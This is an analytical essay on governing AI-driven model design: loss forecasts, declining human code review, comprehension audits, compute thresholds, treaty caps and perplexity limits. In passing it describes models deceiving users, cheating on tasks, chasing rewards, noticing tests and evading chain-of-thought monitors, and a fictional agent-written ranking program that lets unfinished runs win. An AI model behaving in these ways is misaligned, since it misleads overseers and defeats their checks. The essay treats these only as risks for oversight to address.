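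Abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time will finish about one attempt in a thousand. At 80 percent per step it finishes 11 percent of attempts, and at 95 percent it finishes 60 percent. Somebody who tests only whether the model finishes the task sees almost no successes for a long time and then a rapid rise. Measuring accuracy on single steps would help here, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that predicting performance on particular tasks remains hard even with carefully chosen measures.

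*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sorted tasks by how performance changed as models grew. Performance improved predictably on some tasks, but on others it got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, or was too noisy to judge. Lourie and colleagues put the share of those tasks that scaled reliably at as little as 39 percent.

There is an important exception for models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that such models have about the same abilities whenever they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. The finding held when they checked it on a few simple tasks for their two transformer designs. So if the laboratory puts the new layer into its usual model, keeps the data unchanged and forecasts a loss of 1.86, the reviewer can look for an older model that reached 1.86 on the same data and see what it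 can do.

Judging a design by an older model with the same loss works well when the design reaches an existing level of ability with less compute. It fails when the forecast loss is lower than any the laboratory has reached, because there is no older model to examine, and those are the runs whose abilities a reviewer most needs to know. It also fails when the data change, which matters for the restricted designer. The biologist can measure the layer's loss on genomes without learning what the layer will be able to do after a colleague trains it on internet data. The same dependence on data complicates proposals for industry limits based on pretraining loss. The forecast also covers only pretraining, so it misses any abilities a model gains from reinforcement learning.

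### How the model will behave

The reviewer can learn something about the successor's behavior from the training plan. The plan's data and rewards, which are not in the layer's code, determine whether the successor will know about people and act as an agent. To judge whether it will keep the restrictions of the system that designed it, she has to review the data and rewards along with the architecture, and her approval should apply only to that combination.

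But a reviewer who knows that a model will be an agent still doesn't know whether it will be honest. The proxy models can't help much, because a network with 20 million parameters writes barely connected sentences and so will not deceive a user or cheat on a long task, whatever its rewards encourage. The 7-billion-parameter test is more informative if the laboratory applies the planned post-training to the model. Some bad habits will show up at that size, and the laboratory can then change the rewards before the expensive run, but the test will not reveal habits that depend on abilities the smaller model lacks. A safety case for the training run, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, has to rely on the same evidence.

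### How much people still read

All these checks take a reviewer's time, and AI can produce code much faster than people can read it. The best evidence on how this affects review comes from ordinary software teams that use general-purpose AI. Programmers on these teams submit their work as *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

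| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month. Approvals without comments roughly doubled and accounted for nearly all the extra work, so a company that counted approvals would have recorded more reviewing than ever.

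He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary software, where a bad change tends to break something, but less so about a training method, which can run without errors and still produce a model with unwanted abilities or habits. The results also come from a single company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them.

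In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analyzed 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI, and compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI. The true share is probably higher, since many tools leave no trace. People reviewed about 80 percent of the requests without such traces, about the same as before. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted requests, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to repositories with more contributors. Review was least common for 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in 2024 and fewer than 30 percent by 2026.

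Comments fell much more than reviews did. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to 46 percent of that for requests with no sign of AI and 36 percent for those with AI. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced attention, but it may be the same attention spread over more code. Their regular contributors were submitting 2.8 times as much code as in 2024, so if comments per line fell to 46 percent, total comments per contributor rose by about 30 percent. This is a rough check because the two figures cover somewhat different groups, but it fits what He and colleagues saw, which is that reviewers comment about as much as before and more code gets no comment.

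*On Autopilot?* (2026), another analysis of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny for such pull requests than core members did.

### What people understand when AI writes the code

A reviewer needs to understand what she reads, as well as have time to read it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, but they did not finish significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how the library worked. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where both researchers did the work. The gap was widest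 on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns, with average scores from 24 to 86 percent. The best scores came from people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They took about 24 minutes, no longer than the average for programmers without AI. These differences may be partly chance, because only about 26 people were spread over the six patterns. The assistant was also an old model, GPT-4o. The overall loss of understanding agrees with a trial of about a thousand high-school students that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews. An AI tutor raised the students' scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam without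 AI by 17 percent.

Chan and colleagues expect something similar in AI research, where people who no longer do the work by hand could lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors. They also point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and that automating routine jobs gives researchers more time for oversight. Researchers may not use the time that way, however. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

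### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, similar to a doctoral oral examination, in which laboratories directly test whether their staff understand what AI has produced. They argue that the "explicit human approval" IDAIS asked for is meaningless if the approver does not understand the work.

Suppose an engineer has built the biologist's layer into the laboratory's recipe for language models. Outside auditors who have spent time learning the company's systems monitor its code changes, experiments and use of computing power. They choose the layer for review at random or because something looks wrong, such as a jump in the amount of code with few review comments. They study the code and the record of decisions without telling the team. If they chose the layer at random, they must then continue the review. Otherwise, they can stop and write a short report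 if they find little risk or good evidence that people understood the work.

They then call a meeting at short notice, so the team can't cram. For up to ninety minutes they ask what the layer does, why the team chose it, how it fails and what changed during its development. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer. No one person has to know everything, but someone present must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The team must know the architecture, code and research process thoroughly, and be familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that yet. The audit therefore tests whether the team knows what it built, but doesn't establish how the trained model will behave.

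The team passes, passes on condition that it fixes some gap by a deadline, or fails. After a failure, the team must stop developing the layer, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on that layer. "Release" includes use inside the company, even for testing. The hold lasts until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap, and an appeal does not lift it. A department that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. A team that doesn't meet the auditors in time is on hold until it does. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a bad result, because that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

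Bodkin and colleagues do not say whether another team could start a full-scale run using the layer in the meantime. A laboratory that wants the audit to serve as a gate before training would have to add such runs to the list of things a failure stops.

They illustrate a failure with a fictional case, which an AI drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that trains many variants of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70 percent of it. The team leader describes it fluently and says that runs that end early drop out of the ranking. An auditor asks to see where that happens in the code. The program actually fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median score of the finished runs, so an unfinished run can win. Nobody on the team knows whether one has. Every pull request had gone through review, and all the usual indicators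 looked healthy.

In a second invented case, an engineer makes a poor decision about an odd test result, admits under questioning that he can't justify it, and still passes the audit. The audit measures understanding, and bad scientific judgment is handled through recommendations and coaching, so a pass does not show that a design is safe.

The prospect of an audit might itself improve review. People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them, a habit known as *automation bias*. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. A reviewer whose restricted system has been right about physics for a year could easily fall into the habit, but she has a reason to read its latest design if she knows someone may ask her to explain it.

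### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. The chance that n random audits all miss the problem is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability p, auditors need 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ to be at least p, which gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f),

rounded up to a whole number.

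| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

For a failure rate of 25 percent and a 99 percent chance of detection, the formula gives 16.008, so auditors need to do 17 audits, which is a small number for a large laboratory. At a failure rate of 1 percent, they would need to do 459 for the same chance of detection.

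The calculation assumes that failures are independent. They probably cluster, because a team that leaves everything to its coding agents will do so in all its work. Clustering doesn't matter if auditors choose at random from the whole laboratory. But learning each team's systems takes time, so auditors are tempted to do several audits on the same team. Suppose that a quarter of all teams would fail every audit and the rest would pass. Auditing seventeen randomly chosen teams once each still gives a 99 percent chance of finding a failure. If the auditors spread the seventeen audits over only four teams, the chance falls to 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent, because further audits of a team only repeat its first result.

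Auditors also miss real failures. If they recognize only half of them, the rate they can detect drops from 25 to 12.5 percent, and they need 35 audits. More audits can make up for independent mistakes, but not for a blind spot the auditors all share. If there is a 10 percent chance that none of them would recognize the kind of misunderstanding that has spread through a laboratory, no number of audits can raise the chance of detection above 90 percent.

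Finding one failure is a modest goal. If a laboratory produces 100 contributions in a quarter and nobody properly understands 25 of them, auditing 17 at random will catch about four of those 25. The other 21 go ahead unless the auditors look further. Sampling can warn a laboratory that its people are ceasing to understand the work, but it is weak protection against any particular design that nobody understands. But only a few designs reach a full-scale run, and the laboratory could audit every one of those.

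Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, using 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the staff's. Paying for those hours would cost little compared with a training run that costs millions of dollars. Among other things, the pilot would measure whether two auditors give the same team the same grade, which isn't yet known.

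### If the designer knows nothing about people

A restricted designer makes part of the reviewer's job easier. It is poorly equipped to manipulate her, so she can treat its description of the design as a set of technical claims and test them one by one.

A design from a STEM AI, a system trained only on science and mathematics, may be no easier to understand than one from a general-purpose model. Chan and colleagues warn that automated research may produce results that people find hard to follow, for example because they use new mathematics, and a STEM AI could well do this more than most systems. It may also explain its designs poorly, because a good explanation requires some idea of what the reviewer already knows and where she is likely to get lost, which a STEM AI isn't supposed to have. She could ask a general-purpose model to explain the design, but she would then be relying on a system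 that is able to persuade people.

The restricted system can help with the technical claims. For instance, it might supply a proof that the layer's computation grows in proportion to input length, and a separate program could check the proof. It can't help predict behavior, because it would have no evidence about how its successor would treat people after training on the internet.

### Keeping people inside the research

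A reviewer who had worked on the design from the start would have less to catch up on. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people and instead build AI that is good at doing research with them. People and AI would choose problems, invent methods, plan experiments and analyze errors together. Drexler would have called this participation, the form of oversight he considered optional.

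Weston and Foerster argue that having people and AI do research together would be safer, because people at every step can see where the research is heading and change its direction. They argue that it would also be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things and AI can't yet do the whole job. They offer no experiment to support the claim about speed, but at least for October 2026, it fits METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

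The obvious reply is that people are slow, and that this will matter more as AI improves. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, nine for work by AI and computers and one for work by people. Removing the people would save 10 percent. If AI then gets ten times faster, its nine days shrink to 0.9, the cycle takes 1.9 days, and people account for more than half of it. However fast AI becomes, the cycle can't take less than the one day of human work. Bodkin and colleagues quote a prediction by Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more ways, so their argument about speed will weaken over time, and the case for keeping people involved will eventually have to rest on safety alone.

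Someone who approves ten AI experiments an hour without comment is not really taking part in the research. Results from the best performers in Shen and Tamkin's trial suggest that real engagement may take little time on small tasks, though nobody has shown this for research that runs for months.

Co-improvement also fits badly with a restricted designer. Weston and Foerster want AI that can brainstorm, debate and help a group reach agreement, all of which require a good understanding of people. A laboratory that limits its system's knowledge for safety has to give up most of these abilities. Its researchers would have to pose the problems, interpret the answers and explain them to one another, while the restricted system supplied only the designs.

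## Control over computing power

A limit on computing power can be enforced without understanding the design being trained, whether it came from a person, a general-purpose AI or a restricted system. Someone multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, then compares the total with the limit. Reviewing the design itself requires much more knowledge. A reviewer may need days to check one design and still can't predict how the trained model will behave.

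### Why chips can serve as a chokepoint

A *chokepoint* is a resource or decision that every route to a trained model must use, so that whoever controls it controls the outcome. Ideas make a poor chokepoint. The biologist's long-sequence layer, for example, is a few pages of text that anyone can copy, email or ask for again. Data are nearly as hard to hold back, since anyone can download much of the internet. Computing power is a better chokepoint because it requires physical chips, which can't be copied like text or data. The full-scale run in the earlier example needs ten thousand specialized chips for seventeen days.

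Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the founding case for this kind of control in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is detectable, because large runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip with about the speed assumed in the earlier examples, draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them can use seven megawatts before cooling, as much as several thousand homes. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse a buyer, and easy to count. Finally, very few companies can supply it. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

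This argument applies only to large runs. No electricity company would notice a proxy run.

### Who sees a run coming

Whoever allocates the laboratory's chips is the first to know about a full-scale run. If the laboratory rents the chips, the cloud company also sees the booking. It can count the chips and may be able to tell from the traffic between them that they are working on one job, but it doesn't normally look at the customer's code. If the laboratory owns its chips, the manufacturer knows how many it sold and the electricity supplier knows how much power the building draws, but neither knows whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

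An outside body that wants to act before a run starts therefore needs the laboratory to report its plans. A useful report would give the planned number of parameters and training tokens, the number and type of chips, where they are, and the dates. An inspector can then estimate the compute in two ways. One is the formula 6ND, and the other is

C ≈ (number of chips) × (operations per second on each chip) × (seconds).

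Suppose the laboratory declares a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. That training would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but the laboratory has booked ten thousand chips for seventeen days, enough for about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspector would want to know what the other 85 percent of the capacity is for. The explanation may be innocent, because chips break, sit idle or serve other projects. She also has to know which number format the run uses. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an estimate that assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two.

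Several parties could stop a training run. Whoever allocates the laboratory's computing power can refuse the request. A cloud company can turn down the booking or cut off the run partway through. A government can forbid chipmakers to sell to certain countries or customers, as the United States does with export controls. This works slowly against anyone who already has chips, because chips last for years. If a laboratory owns its data center, only the laboratory or a government that knows about the run can stop it.

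The simplest rule is a *compute threshold*, which requires a report or permission for any single training run above some number of FLOP. Some laws already impose duties above such thresholds, typically 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

### An international cap

The strictest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

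They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model. The 100-billion-parameter run from the earlier table, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal. Retraining DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, which they estimate would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also be illegal. But the proxy run and both tests in that table fall below 10²² FLOP, so a laboratory could show that the biologist's layer works in a model with 7 billion parameters without asking anyone for permission.

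The two governments would not trust each other, so most of the plan concerns verifying compliance. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through supply records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips, and would first determine whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips can later replace some of the inspections.

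Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed here, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore protects the ban quite well but is rather weak protection for the approval requirement. A hundred such hidden clusters, costing $50 million together, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster. That would be hard over ordinary internet connections, but the possibility means the plan can't rely on tracking new chips alone. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

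They concede that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse in this respect because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. The proposal is most useful as an estimate of how much inspection a compute limit would need to work between countries that expect each other to cheat.

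### How a better design gets under the limit

A compute threshold counts operations, and the purpose of a good design is to need fewer of them. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance a method gets from a given amount of compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a model that costs C₀ today will cost C₀/rᵗ after t years, and it falls below a threshold T after

t = ln(C₀/T) / ln r.

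Performance that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require only 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold, after 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually, or after 1.3 years if it improves sixfold annually. A single design that is ten times as efficient would lower the requirement to the threshold immediately. The table gives the FLOP needed for the same performance.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold design now, then threefold a year |
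|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

The usual estimate, which Scher and colleagues use, is that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At those extremes, a tenfold drop takes 1.4 or 3.9 years, so a regulator who sets a threshold can't predict within a factor of two how long it will last.

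Efficiency may have improved faster recently. METR was confident that the doubling of Anthropic's pace did not come from faster growth in training compute. If efficiency had been tripling each year, doubling the overall pace without faster growth in compute would take at least a ninefold improvement in efficiency each year. This inference is crude because METR's index measures finished models, while Ho and colleagues measured only prediction. But it makes sixfold look like a reasonable case to plan for.

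A rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would also miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, released in 2026. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of them took less than that to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

The tenfold jump is so far hypothetical. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, which people invented, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in one step. The largest gain Google reported from using AlphaEvolve on Gemini's training was 1 percent. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps because these would come with little warning. With a steady threefold improvement, people can see the threshold becoming less effective and have time to lower it.

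Even the developer may not know how large an efficiency gain it has. Suppose the biologist's layer gives the same loss as the old design in a proxy run, but its loss falls slightly faster as compute grows, with an α of 0.053 instead of 0.050. In the full-scale run, which uses 50 million times as much compute, the old design would need nearly three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. A regulator who saw only the small runs, where the layer saves no compute, would have no reason to lower the threshold.

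Efficiency gains also weaken the limit on unmonitored chips. If efficiency triples each year, then after two and a half years a cluster of 16 H100s could do what takes 256 of them today. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, the treaty would by then have to reduce the permitted cluster from 16 chips to one. Ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues think that monitoring those might be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

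To address this, the treaty would also restrict research. It would prohibit work that makes general AI models more capable, and inspectors would check that training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist. A new type of layer would not be on such a list. The treaty would make exceptions for narrow, useful applications, and a genome model might well qualify. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody used the same code to train a model on data from the public internet.

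Scher and colleagues think the research ban could be verified partly because few people, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills the research requires. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers among them and notice which topics they stop publishing on. A restricted system with machine learning expertise weakens this argument considerably, because it gives anyone who can use it access to some of those skills and can write a proposal in seconds without any colleague finding out. Scher and colleagues say that once an AI can do much of the work of AI development, controls must cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive. A treaty signed after such an AI exists would have to start with those more invasive controls.

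### Work that a single-run limit misses

A threshold on single runs works best if a model's abilities come from one enormous run, which isn't the case for much of the work described earlier. ASI-ARCH's experiments would fall far below any of the thresholds, even when added together. A rule could add up all the runs in a larger search, but it would then need to define where one search ends and the next begins.

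It also has to define what counts as part of a run. The million attempts of reinforcement learning in the earlier example took 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which on its own is below even the treaty's limit of 10²² for monitoring. If the base model's 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is included, they would be part of a banned run. Counting all the compute that went into a model solves this for new models, but it doesn't help much when someone starts from parameters that are already public, because that compute was used long ago, perhaps by a different company in another country.

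Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training a model and using one, which is the first distinction inspectors would look for. During this training, some chips generate the model's practice answers, and their work looks very much like serving customers.

Thresholds on training runs are least suited to compute spent when a model is used. Reasoning models get better results by writing long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and none of that counts as training. Scher and colleagues name this as an early sign that their plan could stop being sufficient. If a laboratory ran many copies of its restricted designer on a thousand chips for six months, it would use about as many operations as training the 100-billion-parameter model, but a threshold on training runs would not cover this use. The laboratory would produce a very large number of designs and, if it ranked them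 well, would find a few good ones.

### Dividing up a company's chips

A rule on how a company divides all its compute would also cover this work. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from AI Futures Project in August 2026, includes one such rule. Each company would have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it makes public. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable, including training runs, experiments and AI systems that do research. The proposals followed an open letter in which over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help make slower development possible.

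A company with 100,000 chips at the speed assumed throughout could use five percent of them, or 5,000 chips, to complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in 35 days if it did nothing else with them. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about eight years on those 5,000 chips, compared with less than five months on all 100,000. A floor like this slows every run without prohibiting any particular one.

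A better design also weakens the floor. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, the company could match the eight-year run in under ten months. But it would still be subject to the rule, whereas the same gain would exempt it from a threshold. Every proxy run and every hour of the restricted designer's work would still take chips away from the big run. The company could also buy more chips to enlarge its 5 percent share, though it would then have to find customers for 70 percent of the added chips.

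The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check the division from inside, with the access of a trusted employee. Their hardest task would be establishing that work for customers really is for customers. A company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, have that firm generate training data or run attempts for reinforcement learning, and take back the graded results. The proposal would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. A customer could also pay to run the restricted designer and pass its designs back to the laboratory's engineers, and a ban on buying training data would not clearly cover a few pages describing an architecture.

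For the safety share, auditors would mostly check whether the company had published its work. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most research is partly both. But a company that has to publish its code and results has little reason to use this compute to improve its models, since it would bear the whole cost and its competitors would also benefit. Requiring too much openness could backfire, because companies might keep their best methods out of their safety research to avoid revealing them. The proposal starts the required safety share at a harmless 5 percent and raises it if the arrangement works. It would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, which is what a restricted designer produces. Auditors are still supposed to make sure that companies publish any progress on capabilities,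 so the arrangement would depend heavily on how firmly they enforced this.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed percentage has another drawback. Most of the extra time it gains comes while models are still relatively weak, rather than when they are strong and extra time is more useful. The project would prefer to limit each company's overall risk, as judged by independent assessors, but it thinks percentages are harder for a hostile government to misuse. Percentages also apply to every company in the same way.

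### Limits on prediction loss

Thresholds and floors both limit what goes into a model. A limit on how well the finished model performs would stay effective as designs improve, because a more efficient design would still reach it, only sooner. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a limit in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI relies mostly on abilities a model gains by learning to predict a very large collection of data, and that developers should therefore compare their models by how well they predict.

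The measure is *log-perplexity*, another name for the average loss per token on text the model did not see in training. *Perplexity* is e to the power of that number, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. OpenAI takes its test text from its own codebase. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the values are lower than in the earlier examples.

OpenAI published 13 values. The table includes the two values for older models from The Free Press Journal and four from IT之家's article, which also reports scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission, and announced the result in a reply that thezvi reprinted.

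| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | |

Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics once their log-perplexity fell below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones. This range happens to contain ln 2 (about 0.693), where the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

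Models may soon reach the range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's values. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A model at 0.76 would reach the range in about five or six months at the recent pace, or around three years at the earlier one. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

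Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects these monitors to become less reliable as models improve. He also wants developers to agree on ways to test such models, and on how to attack one another's safety cases, by the time anyone first uses them.

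Most of the proposal's details are missing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he also did not say what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without these details, a developer that reaches the limit can't tell what it has to do to continue.

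### Problems with the measure

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reprints. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows its lowest possible value, the E of the earlier formulas. As models approach that floor, he expects ever smaller improvements in perplexity to bring ever larger gains in ability. Evenly spaced limits would then allow a bigger jump in ability at each step.

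Comparison is also harder because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.57, and only the second falls below a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file fixes this, because that number is the same for both models. OpenAI employees quickly replied that such adjustments are easy, and Microsoft's AI chief has suggested this one. But companies would still need to share a test text without training on it.

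A developer could also cheat by making its model look worse than it is, the reverse of the usual concern. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one test token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. This adds ln(1,000,000)/200, or 0.07, to its score, so a model that would otherwise score 0.69 scores 0.76 and appears well within a limit of 0.70. An auditor who looked at the errors would catch this trick, but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, and Larsen and colleagues consider it less open to gaming than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

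The most serious objection to a limit on loss is that it misses training done after the base model is finished. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but argued that loss is a poor limit by itself because reinforcement learning does not affect it. The table above supports his argument. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15 points higher on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

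According to IT之家, Kaplan also replied that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score by any means available. He added that Anthropic's larger recent models have scored better on its automated tests for misaligned behavior, so limiting pretraining might also limit a source of good behavior. The scores ranged from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan cautioned that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which makes these scores harder to interpret. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps build the next.

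In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised another problem, which is that researchers keep finding better methods while a loss limit holds, so progress accumulates and can arrive all at once when the limit ends. This matters a great deal for a restricted designer, which could keep writing proposals throughout a pause and test them in small models whose loss is far from the limit. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute. Larsen and colleagues also think other measures would do more, but they would include a loss limit as part of a larger system.

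The measure also doesn't distinguish restricted models from unrestricted ones. A STEM AI trained heavily on programming might predict OpenAI's code extremely well with no knowledge of people. An agent trained mostly on conversations could score worse on the same code and still be far better at persuading people to serve its goals.

### Before training or during it

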